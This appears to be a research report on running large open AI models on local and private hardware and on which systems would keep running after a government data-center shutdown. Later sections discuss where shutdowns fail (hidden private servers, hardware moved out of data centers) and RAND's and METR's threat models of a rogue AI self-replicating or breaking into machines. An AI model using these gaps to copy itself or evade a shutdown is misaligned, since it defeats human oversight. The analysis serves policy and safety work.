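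The technique spread quickly in the spring of 2026. Willison (2026) reported in March that Dan Woods had run the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in 48 GB of memory. Five days later, another user was running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB, and a third was running Qwen3.5 397B on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

Colibrì attracted attention in July, when Ferreira (2026) reported in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* that it ran GLM-5.2 with only 25 GB of memory. The 1.5 TB in the title is the model's size at 16 bits, but Colibrì used a 4-bit copy of about 370 GB, according to the download page *GLM-5.2*. About 10 GB of that copy stayed in memory, and each token needed another 11 GB of experts.

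Colibrì generated 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take between 1.4 and 2.8 hours. Its creator wrote in *Show HN*, "I just wanted it to work at all costs, even slowly."

That early copy was also less capable than it could have been, because it used a single scale for each row of weights, which makes the rounding less accurate. Colibrì's developers now warn against such copies, which scored about 9 points lower in their quality tests and sometimes repeated the same text endlessly. They recommend a 429 GB version with a separate scale for each small group of weights.

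Better hardware has made streaming faster. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* reports about 0.4 tokens per second for a different program on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card and 30 GB of memory. Colibrì's developers list 1.83 tokens per second for GLM-5.2 on a 128 GB desktop with an AMD chip. With six RTX 5090s and enough memory to avoid using the disk, the model reached about 9 tokens per second.

Kimi K3 is harder to stream. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the developers of a program called WASTE report 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, or about 3 seconds per token, on a 64 GB MacBook Pro. They compressed the experts to 3 bits, which reduced the data needed per token from 22.6 GB to 17 GB. Reading from the drive took about half the time, and calculation took most of the rest. An external USB drive would take 13 seconds or more per token.

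Processing prompts is an even bigger problem than generating answers. WASTE processes prompts at 0.47 tokens per second, so a 4,000-token prompt takes almost two and a half hours. Someone could leave a short question running overnight, but could not use the model for long documents or as an agent.

### Linking several desktops

People can also connect several computers to get enough memory. The simplest method gives each computer a few consecutive layers of the model. Each computer processes its layers and passes the result to the next, so with a single user only one works at a time, and the extra computers don't increase speed.

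Tensor parallelism avoids the waiting by giving every computer a slice of every layer. They all work on the same token at once but have to combine their results in each layer before any can continue. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so even short delays add up.

Apple reduced these delays in late 2025 with a feature that lets linked Macs read each other's memory directly. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that the feature sped up the older Kimi K2 from 5 to 25 tokens per second. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four such Macs, lent by Apple, that would have cost just under $40,000.

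MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who linked four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. He used a version of Kimi K3 that kept all the experts and took up 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. The cluster processed prompts at 238 tokens per second and generated text at 14.7. It took about four hours to build a web app, while a cloud service using other models finished the same job in about 15 minutes.

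The four Macs took 68 milliseconds per token. At 2.3 bits, they had to read about 30 GB for each token, which should take only 9 milliseconds when split among them. Most of the time must have gone to calculating and combining results, so better software could probably make the same machines much faster.

Ziskind's Macs cost about $16,000 each, and Apple no longer sells that model. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) lists the successor with the M5 Ultra chip at a starting price of $5,499 with 96 GB of memory. Upgrading to 256 GB costs $4,000 more, so four of those machines would cost about $38,000. They should be able to hold the same version of Kimi, since none of Ziskind's Macs used more than 215 GB. Apple showed four Mac Studios running from a single wall outlet, so a household could power them.

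These machines make little financial sense while the cloud is available. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens. At 14.7 tokens per second, Ziskind's Macs could generate 464 million tokens a year running nonstop, which would cost about $4,600 from Moonshot. At that rate, it would take almost 14 years to recover the Macs' $64,000 price, even with free electricity. People who buy such a setup usually want privacy or independence, and there are probably not many of them.

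Setting one up also takes skill. *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios* is a guide to running one model across two Macs, written after many hours of work and several restarts.

### Splitting a model across the internet

Volunteers who live far apart can pool their computers to run a model. Petals, a research project that began in 2022, gave each volunteer a few consecutive layers of a model. The user's computer turned the text into numbers, found a chain of volunteers who together held all the layers, and sent the numbers through it. The last volunteer returned the result, and the user's computer chose the next token. Petals ran the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM at about one token per second. Later systems, such as Parallax from the company Gradient, work on the same principle.

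Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a much longer chain, with 93 volunteers, because each layer takes up about 17 GB and a gaming card with 24 or 32 GB can hold only one. If each transfer took 30 milliseconds, a typical delay between distant homes, the network alone would add 2.8 seconds per token, and the model would run no faster than it does on one laptop with a fast drive.

Volunteers with 128 GB desktops could hold six layers each, which shortens the chain to 16 machines. At 273 GB per second, the bandwidth of Nvidia's DGX Spark, the total time would be:

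16 × 0.03 + 52 ÷ 273 = 0.67 seconds per token

That is 1.5 tokens per second. A chain like this could serve several users at once, since each machine would be idle most of the time. But it would break whenever one volunteer disconnected. If each of 93 volunteers were online 99% of the time, all 93 would be online at once only 39% of the time, so the network would need spare copies of every layer.

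### One server instead of a cluster

Thunder Compute's advice is out of date for the newest servers. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists AMD's MI355X with 288 GB of memory, so eight of them have 2,304 GB, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its original 4-bit precision. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* found that each accelerator could process 1,622 tokens per second in total while every user still got 50 tokens per second.

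A server with eight of Nvidia's older H200s has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, which is too little for Kimi K3's original files. QuantTrio's compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, fits on one such server, with room for about 700,000 tokens of text.

Neither kind of server is practical in a home. Eight MI355X accelerators can draw more than 11 kilowatts and need powerful cooling. But a university or a company with a server room could run one. Whether a shutdown order would reach it is a legal and practical question rather than a technical one.

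### Models of 100 to 600 billion parameters

Colibrì's developers tested many open models on one PC with a 24 GB workstation card, 62 GB of ordinary memory and two fast drives. All the model files were heavily compressed, to roughly 3 bits per parameter or fewer.

| Model | Parameters | File size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 125 billion, plus a lookup table | 68 GB | 51 |
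| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 85 GB | 6.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 309 billion | 106 GB | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | About 750 billion | 202 GB | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 594 GB | 0.35 |

The graphics card and system memory total 86 GB. Qwen3.8 Flash Next fits with memory left over and runs at a comfortable speed. The next two models read some of their experts from disk and are much slower, and the largest two read most of their weights from disk.

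A desktop with 128 GB of shared memory can run DeepSeek V4 Flash well. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* reports 26 tokens per second on one machine, close to the limit of 28 calculated in *Fully custom CUDA-native Deepseek 4 Flash optimized for 1x Spark! antirez/ds4*. That limit comes from dividing a measured bandwidth of about 225 GB per second by the calculated 8 GB read for each token.

noze also gives 82 tokens per second for two linked DGX Sparks. Twice the bandwidth would allow only 56, so this figure probably relies on speculative decoding or on several requests at once. A second machine has another advantage, because one DGX Spark can hold the model only at less than 4 bits. Classmethod's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units* reports that the model passed all of the site's own tests of tool use and code repair on two machines.

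DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is larger but almost as fast to run. It has 552 billion parameters and another 196 billion in lookup tables, but it uses only 16 billion to generate text and 8 billion to process a prompt. The download is 511 GB, but the lookup tables can be kept in ordinary memory, which leaves about 314 GB for the graphics cards. Four 96 GB workstation cards can hold that, and the cache for a million tokens adds only about 1 GB. At 4.5 bits per parameter, generating each token requires reading about 9 GB of weights, so even if the cards worked one after another, the maximum speed would be around 200 tokens per second.

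The extra hardware may bring a large gain in ability. According to vLLM, DeepSeek reports that the October version scored 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks on which Artificial Analysis measured 5.6% for Qwen3.8 27B. DeepSeek ran its test at the highest reasoning setting, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the test setup alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. On the PC with the 24 GB card, a version compressed to between 1 and 2 bits generated about 5 tokens per second, but compression that severe could remove much of the gain in ability.

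Some developers now design mid-sized models for personal machines from the start. Edge0 (2026) reports that the 145-billion-parameter model it released in November generates more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop and needs at most 29 GB of memory. About 10 billion parameters are active for each token. The most frequently used experts stay in graphics memory, the others in ordinary memory, and 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on the drive. Each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices, which reduces the amount of data to store and move.

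The speed of 80 tokens per second is believable. At 4 bits, 10 billion parameters take up 5 GB, so that speed would require 400 GB per second of bandwidth, or less with the speculative decoding that Edge0 uses. The memory figure of 29 GB is harder to interpret. Edge0 also describes a 40 GB library of experts in ordinary memory, so the 29 GB can't include everything the program keeps there. Edge0's claim that the model rivals some frontier cloud models is also based on the company's own comparisons.

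### Which models are practical on which machines

In the table, a model counts as practical if it generates at least 10 tokens per second, slow at 1 to 10, and unusable below 1. Entries marked "est." are estimated from bandwidth and results for similar models.

| Machine | DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552B) | GLM-5.2 (about 750B) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or PC with up to 64 GB, no large graphics card | About 1, barely usable | Unusable (est.) | Unusable | Unusable |
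| PC with a 24 GB card and 64 GB of memory | Slow | Slow | Unusable | Unusable |
| Desktop with 128 GB of shared memory | Practical | Slow (est.) | Slow | About 1 at best (est.) |
| Server with 768 GB of memory and two gaming cards | Practical (est.) | Practical (est.) | Slow (est.) | Slow |
| Four linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each | Practical | Practical (est.) | Practical (est.) | Practical for chat, slow for agents |
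| Server with eight of the newest accelerators | Practical | Practical | Practical | Practical |

A slow model can still be useful if nobody is waiting for it. Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 67,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. If Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote as much, the four Macs would need a little over an hour for each task, the home-built server almost five hours, and the laptop more than two days, not counting the time to read the files.

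## What would keep running after a data-center shutdown

A shutdown order stops a model only if the government can find the hardware and has power over someone who controls it. To stop Claude or GPT, it would have to reach a few large companies, but to stop a model that runs on a gaming PC, it would have to reach every owner of such a PC. The strongest open models fall between these extremes because they can run at hosting companies, in clouds, and on rented racks or private servers.

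Deciding whether to order a shutdown would also take time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it. While real officials tried to find that out, people could download models and move hardware.

### Developers, hosting companies and clouds

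OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. A government could therefore order either the developer to switch off a closed model or its cloud providers to cut off the developer. Either order could probably take effect within hours.

Many more companies host open models, but a large share of them rent their chips, so a shutdown order to cloud providers would stop them too. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The five largest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 server chip), or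 a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Contacting five companies would therefore be enough to reach most of the world's AI chips. Reaching the rest would take longer because there are dozens of smaller AI clouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. A US order would probably stop Claude and GPT everywhere, but Moonshot could keep serving Kimi K3.1 Pro from China unless the Chinese government joined the shutdown.

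Some firms own their servers but rent space for them in someone else's data center, an arrangement called colocation. The data center's operator supplies the power and can cut it off without the customer's help. But the operator may not know which customers run AI, and would have to either check or cut power to every customer's servers, including those of banks and hospitals.

### Private servers and the 16-chip limit

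The most detailed plan for finding AI chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments register and monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limit, which MIRI chose partly to exclude most household use.

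The plan restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. The limit is 16 chips because 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of the size the draft prohibits. The authors think that stopping people from running models would require more invasive measures, and that preventing the use of models whose weights are already public isn't feasible.

A limit based on arithmetic also misses much of the hardware that can run a large model, because running one depends mainly on memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. Two servers with eight H200s each would count as 16 H100s and stay within the limit. Together they have 2,256 GB, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its original precision. Eight of AMD's newer MI355X accelerators would exceed the limit, because each does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

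Larger groups of chips are easier to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, although the draft treaty allows only 120 days. Single chips would never go on the register.

Detection methods also change with the size of the site. Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 100. To find clusters of 16 chips, the plan relies mainly on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. Sales records help only somewhat at this size. These methods suit a treaty meant to last decades much better than an emergency that may be over in weeks.

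It is hard to say how many servers of this kind exist. According to the market research company IDC, cloud and shared facilities accounted for more than 86% of spending on AI hardware in the third quarter of 2025 (Fernandez, 2026), up from 84.1% in the previous quarter (IDC, 2025). The rest of the third-quarter spending, less than 14% or at most $12 billion, went to hardware that companies, universities and governments installed for themselves.

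At MIRI's price for H100s, $12 billion would buy the chips for 48,000 eight-chip servers. The number of private servers bought that quarter must be much lower, because a server costs more than its chips and some of the money went to large corporate data centers and national laboratories that any government could find. But even a tenth of 48,000 would be 4,800 servers from a single quarter.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, but they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have registered all the larger clusters.

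Nvidia's sales suggest that ownership of data-center hardware may have started to spread out again in 2026. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* attributes $48.7 billion of data-center revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2027 to the largest cloud and internet companies and $40.3 billion to all other customers, whose share rose from 31% to 45% in three quarters. Most of that hardware probably went to smaller AI clouds. A shutdown order could still reach them, but they outnumber the largest companies and would be harder to contact quickly.

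### Personal machines

No plan in this literature includes switching off people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer machines at all, and add that trying would be morally undesirable.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, considers far more drastic measures. It assumes that a dangerous AI has already spread around the world. It cites a 2024 threat model by the research group METR for the idea that an AI could copy itself across the internet and coordinate its copies. Vermeer assesses three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

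- **Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Buildings weaken the pulse, and devices on long cables suffer most. A laptop running on battery indoors would therefore be among the likelier survivors, although damage to the power grid would eventually stop it too.
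- **Internet shutdown.** Nine of the twelve organizations that run the internet's root name servers have their headquarters in the United States. Switching those servers off would stop most website lookups after about a day. But an AI could use stored numerical addresses instead, and a model that is already on a disk doesn't need the internet to run.
- **AI against AI.** Defenders could release programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising than the other two but highly speculative.

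The last option conflicts with a data-center shutdown. Vermeer points out that the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power on scattered devices, while its hunters could use entire data centers. If the government switched those data centers off, the hunters would lose their main advantage, so it would have reason to keep some large facilities running under its own control.

The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, though Vermeer expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy. Cutting the power to homes would stop gaming PCs across a district, along with refrigerators and medical equipment. Phones and laptops would keep running until their batteries ran out.

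### The layers side by side

The times for the first four layers in the table are rough guesses. The times for private servers follow MIRI's schedule. The lag for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also a guess, based on the assumption that the model falls between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best models that can run at home.

| Layer | Hardware | Strongest open model it runs well | Approximate lag, December 2026 | How a government could halt it |
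|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own services | Large clusters, mostly rented | Kimi K3.1 Pro, alongside the closed models | None for the best closed models, 3 months for Kimi | Order to the developer or its cloud supplier, within hours |
| Companies that host open models | Servers, often rented | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Order to the host or its supplier, within hours or days |
| Clouds | Accelerators for hire | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Order to stop renting out accelerators, within a day for the largest clouds and weeks for small ones |
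| Rented space in data centers | Customers' own servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Building operators cut the power, within days or weeks |
| Large private servers | Eight of the newest accelerators | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Mandatory reporting, sales records and inspections, over months or up to two years |
| Small private servers | Four 96 GB workstation cards | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 to 9 months | The same methods, with many servers likely to escape |
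| Gaming PCs | One card with 24 or 32 GB | Qwen4 35B A3B | 6 to 9 months | No practical way, short of cutting power to whole areas |
| Phones | 8 to 12 GB of memory | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 12 to 20 months | No practical way |

The lag stays at three months down to large private servers, while the time needed to halt each layer grows from hours to as much as two years. What keeps running would therefore depend on how long the shutdown lasts. Kimi would still be running in many places after a day, but might be running in very few after two years of determined searching.

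People can also move hardware out of data centers and run it elsewhere. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would go to the largest data centers on the first day, partly to stop people from carrying chips out. A few people could load a server with eight accelerators into a van. The new location would need a strong power supply and good cooling, but no special building.

### How long five million tokens take

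A model that keeps running may still be too slow to do much. If it generated as many tokens per task as Qwen3.8 27B did on the Intelligence Index, five million tokens would cover about 75 of the index's tasks, or one very long project.

Agents also have to process input. The home server with two RTX 5090s that logged a day's work processed about 19 input tokens for every token it generated, not counting text it had already processed and could reuse. At that ratio, generating five million tokens involves processing about 93 million input tokens. The table's speeds are for one job at a time, except for the MI355X server, whose speed is per user with many users at once.

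| Hardware and model | Writing speed (tokens per second) | Time to write 5 million tokens | Time to read 93 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight MI355X accelerators, Kimi K3 | 50 | 28 hours | No measured speed |
| One RTX 5090, Qwen3.8 27B | 81 | 17 hours | 4 to 10 hours |
| Four linked Mac Studios, Kimi K3 | 14.7 | 4 days | 4.5 days |
| Home-built server with 768 GB of memory, Kimi K3 | 4 | 14 days | 15 to 22 days |
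| 64 GB laptop reading from its disk, Kimi K3 | 0.33 | 175 days | Over 6 years |

The gaming card finishes generating text before the server does because its model is much smaller. Speed therefore doesn't hold back a home-runnable model on a good card, though it does hold back a large model on a laptop.

Failed attempts offset some of the gaming card's advantage. If a model's chance of success were the same on every attempt at Terminal-Bench 4's hard command-line tasks, Kimi K3 would need an average of 8 attempts per success and Qwen3.8 27B would need 18. The card generates text 1.6 times as fast as the server but would need 2.3 times as many attempts. Real attempts are less independent, and Qwen would probably never complete some tasks. Repeated attempts also help only if a person or program can tell which one succeeded.

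Work that can be split into separate parts finishes sooner on either kind of hardware. Ten simultaneous sessions on the MI355X server, at 50 tokens per second each, would generate five million tokens in under three hours. Eight sessions on the home server with two RTX 5090s would generate the same number in 74 minutes.

### The combined power of consumer machines

Data centers hold far more expensive chips than homes do, but there are many more homes. Three rough comparisons suggest that the two totals were of a similar order of magnitude around the end of 2025.

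One starts from an old estimate. AI Impacts, a research group, put the combined capacity of all graphics processors at 3.95 × 10²¹ operations per second, with a range from 1.40 to 7.71 × 10²¹. MIRI counts an H100 as 990 trillion operations per second, so this would equal:

3.95 × 10²¹ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 4 million H100-equivalents

That is a fifth of the 20 million in Epoch AI's data. But AI Impacts counted 32-bit operations, and recent gaming cards are several times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. The estimate also includes graphics processors in data centers and leaves out every card sold since.

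An estimate based on electricity use is higher. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, says Fortnite players' machines draw up to 30 gigawatts, according to Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*. The world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If each player's machine draws 300 watts, 30 gigawatts would power 100 million machines. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so they would equal 10 to 33 million H100s. The lower end is more believable because many of these machines are game consoles, which don't normally let their owners install AI software.

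From the start of fiscal 2025 to the middle of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's sales were $473 billion for data centers and $51 billion for what it calls edge computing, a ratio of about nine to one. Our World in Data (2026) found that the edge category combines Nvidia's former non-data-center segments, including gaming and cars. At 2025 prices, an RTX 5090 gaming card (under $2,500) offered at least five times as many operations per dollar as an H100 server chip (about $31,000). Measured in computing power instead of dollars, the ratio would then be closer to two to one, or somewhat higher because newer server chips are better value than the H100.

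However, the gap between data centers and edge computing is widening. In the latest of these quarters, Nvidia earned twelve times as much from data centers as from edge computing.

The consumer total is also very hard to use as one system, because homes have ordinary internet connections while a data center connects its chips with fast cables. Suppose many PCs trained a 27-billion-parameter model together in the usual way, each with its own copy. After every training step, each PC would have to send out 54 GB of corrections to the weights, at 16 bits per weight. That takes 17 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which MIRI treats separate machines as one cluster. At 100 megabits per second it takes 72 minutes, and training needs many thousands of steps. Exchanging corrections less often would help, but a gaming card doesn't have enough memory to train a model of that size in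 full.

Running one large model across many homes is also slow, because each token has to pass through a long chain of machines. The machines belong to millions of people, who switch them off at night and use them for games. Anyone who wanted to run a model this way would have to persuade the owners to take part or break into their computers one by one.

Consumer machines are much better suited to separate tasks. A million gaming cards, each running its own copy of Qwen3.8 27B, could write a total of 81 million tokens per second. They could sort documents, write routine code or send fraudulent messages on a huge scale. They would be much less useful for research-level physics, because the copies all have the same gaps in their knowledge, and if one can't solve a problem, the others usually can't either.

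### Three views of what would survive

The literature supports at least three answers to how much weaker the surviving AI would be. Each is reconstructed from published arguments, and none of the writers cited below argues for it in exactly this form.

**A shutdown would miss only small models, so the AI that survives would be much weaker.** The replication studies by Hintze and by Air and colleagues support this view, because they suggest that large models would find few places to run unnoticed. So does Vermeer's description of a rogue AI relying on whatever scattered devices it can find. On this view, a shutdown would set AI back six to nine months in general ability, well over a year in factual recall and at least 11 months in hacking.

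Private servers are the weak point of a shutdown, because the government could shut them down only if it had months to find them. An owner who ignored the order would probably not be caught in the first weeks, which may be when the shutdown matters most.

**The distinction gives little comfort because the lag is only about a year.** This view rests on Epoch AI's estimate that models running on gaming cards are 6 to 12 months behind frontier models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued. A shutdown can remove only the abilities that frontier models gained in those 6 to 12 months. If models became dangerous before then, people already have dangerous models at home.

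The argument is sound for old dangers but much weaker for new ones, and a new danger is the most likely reason for an emergency order. For example, models that run on home computers have probably not caught up with the jump in hacking skill that frontier models made in April 2026. A shutdown would also stop most training, so home models that were several months behind could stay behind for as long as the shutdown lasted.

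**Private servers run the largest open models and are hard to find, so the headline lag applies after all.** MIRI's work best supports this view, although MIRI uses the findings to argue for an early agreement, before more hardware spreads. Scher and colleagues say that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and their limit leaves a pair of H200 servers running Kimi K3.1 Pro unmonitored. One surviving server can keep a model available to everyone who can connect to it.

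However, most owners of such servers are companies and universities with lawyers, and they would probably obey an order within days. Owners who disobeyed would have to hide from their own staff a machine that draws more than 11 kilowatts, and any employee could report it. MIRI's plan encourages such reports by protecting whistleblowers.

The third view is probably right about the best model that would survive, and the first about most of the computing power. A few hidden servers would keep a model about three months behind the frontier running for a small number of people, while nearly all the other surviving machines would run models at least six months behind. Which matters more depends on the threat. A group that bought a server before the emergency, or an AI system that had copied itself to one, would still have almost all the capabilities of open models. A criminal with a gaming PC,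 or an AI that had to break into new machines after the order, would be limited to the weaker models.

Governments could narrow this gap. Scher and colleagues recommend that authorities start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before any agreement takes effect. That would speed up the first ten days of a search, but Kimi K3.1 Pro needs fewer than twenty chips. To stop it from running, authorities would need a register that included machines a hundred times smaller.

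## Whether the gap is growing or shrinking

In August 2025, the best models that fit on a gaming card were about seven months behind the frontier on most benchmarks. In December 2026, they were six to nine months behind. The lag shows no clear trend because the changes that affect it have opposing effects. Developers need fewer parameters each year to reach a given level of ability, which helps home users. But the largest open models have grown about fourfold, and the memory in affordable machines has hardly grown.

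The gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier now advances almost twice as fast as it did before April 2024, so a model seven months behind in 2026 is roughly twice as far behind in ability as a model seven months behind was in 2023.

### Larger models, nearly the same memory

The table shows how the largest open models grew from DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3. The sizes include only the weights, at 4.5 bits per parameter.

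| Date | Model | Total parameters | Memory for the weights | Top gaming cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 377 GB | 16 RTX 4090s |
| Early 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 563 GB | 18 RTX 5090s |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 956 GB | 30 RTX 5090s |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,575 GB | 50 RTX 5090s |

At that rate, the largest open model doubled in size about every nine months. Alibaba was also building on this scale. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that it previewed a version of Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters three days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out. The growth then paused, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3.

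Over the same period, the memory on Nvidia's top gaming card rose by a third, from 24 GB to 32 GB. Epoch AI estimates that this raised the largest model that fits from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 had 24 times as many parameters as would fit on the best gaming card when it was released, and Kimi K3 has 70 times as many as fit on the current one.

Apple has sold a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of shared memory since November 2023, so the new laptops and desktops with that much memory are a smaller step than they seem, although Ackerman calls the amount a huge leap. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the MacBook Pro's maximum memory stayed the same through three generations of chips, while memory bandwidth rose by about half. In the two years to May 2026, the score of the best open model this laptop could run rose from 10 to 47 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence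 Index, almost entirely because the models improved.

The extra memory made little difference to the final score. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 and takes up 81 GB even when heavily compressed, while Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up 15 GB.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Affordable machines are unlikely to gain much memory soon, because data centers are buying so much of it. IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of the world's memory production capacity, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose 47% for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 63% for flash storage.

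The next table gives IDC's December 2026 forecast, as reported by TechSpot and in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). The 2025 figures for PC shipments and phone prices are calculated from IDC's percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
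| Phones under $200 shipped | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |

PCs are getting more expensive too. *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that average PC prices rose by about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026. IDC expects them to rise 34.8% year on year in the fourth quarter and another 15.7% in 2027. The average PC sold in 2027 would then cost about 40% more than in 2025. Part of that increase comes from cheap models disappearing, so the price of any one machine may rise by less.

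Manufacturers can also hold prices down by putting less memory in each machine. In March, IDC analysts Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected companies to explore lower specifications for this reason. A buyer with a fixed budget may therefore get less memory than last year and have to run a smaller model.

IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC shipments fell by 20.1% in the third quarter, partly because sellers had stocked up before prices rose. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, but much of the new capacity will probably go to AI and server customers first. Gangwar cites industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

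The shortage mostly slows the replacement of home computers, so for the next two years nearly all of home users' gains will have to come from better models.

### What the growth in size does to the lag

The densing law, the finding that the parameters needed for a given ability halve about every 3.5 months, gives a rough way to turn a difference in size into time:

waiting time = months per halving × log₂(large model's parameters ÷ parameters that fit at home)

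A home model limited to 28 billion parameters would need 16 months to catch up with DeepSeek V3, and one limited to 40 billion would need 21 months to catch up with Kimi K3. The growth in size should therefore have added about five months to the time home models need to catch up with the largest open ones.

Nothing like that has happened on general benchmarks, where the best models that run on home computers trail the frontier by only three to six months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does. These benchmarks mostly test skills such as programming and mathematics, in which small models have improved fastest.

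The gap in factual recall has probably grown, even though the gap on general benchmarks, measured in months, has stayed about the same. Recall depends mainly on a model's total number of parameters, and by Li's fit it rises about 5 percentage points each time that number doubles. If that holds for larger models, the growth of data-center models from 24 to 70 times too large for consumer hardware would have added 7 or 8 points to the difference in recall.

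If the 2025 trends had continued, small open models would have caught up with frontier models on LM Arena around April 2027. In Epoch AI's data, small open models gained 125 points a year and frontier models gained 80, and the best small model was 76 points behind in July 2025. But closed models then sped up. According to Tunguz, open and closed models scored about the same on LM Arena for nearly a year after DeepSeek R1, until GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead.

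Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, estimates that the gap has held steady at about six months, although every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that it is closing. He writes about open models of any size, and expects the best of them to stay six to nine months behind.

### When a home computer might match the models of mid-2026

Several people have predicted when a personal machine will run a model as good as the leading ones of mid-2026. Osman expects that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 will run the equivalent of GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters. He bases this on the densing law and calls his estimate conservative.

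One forecast, posted on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, is that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run on consumer hardware in July 2028. That date is Fable 5's release date plus an average past lag of 25 months. Saagar Pateder expects a model at that level to fit in 16 GB in early 2029.

Hesamation (2026) shared a bolder prediction by Yuchen Jin that a gaming PC will run "Fable 5-class intelligence" by the end of 2027. Jin compared a 2024 PC, which ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 tokens per second, with a 2026 PC that runs the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash at 24 tokens per second.

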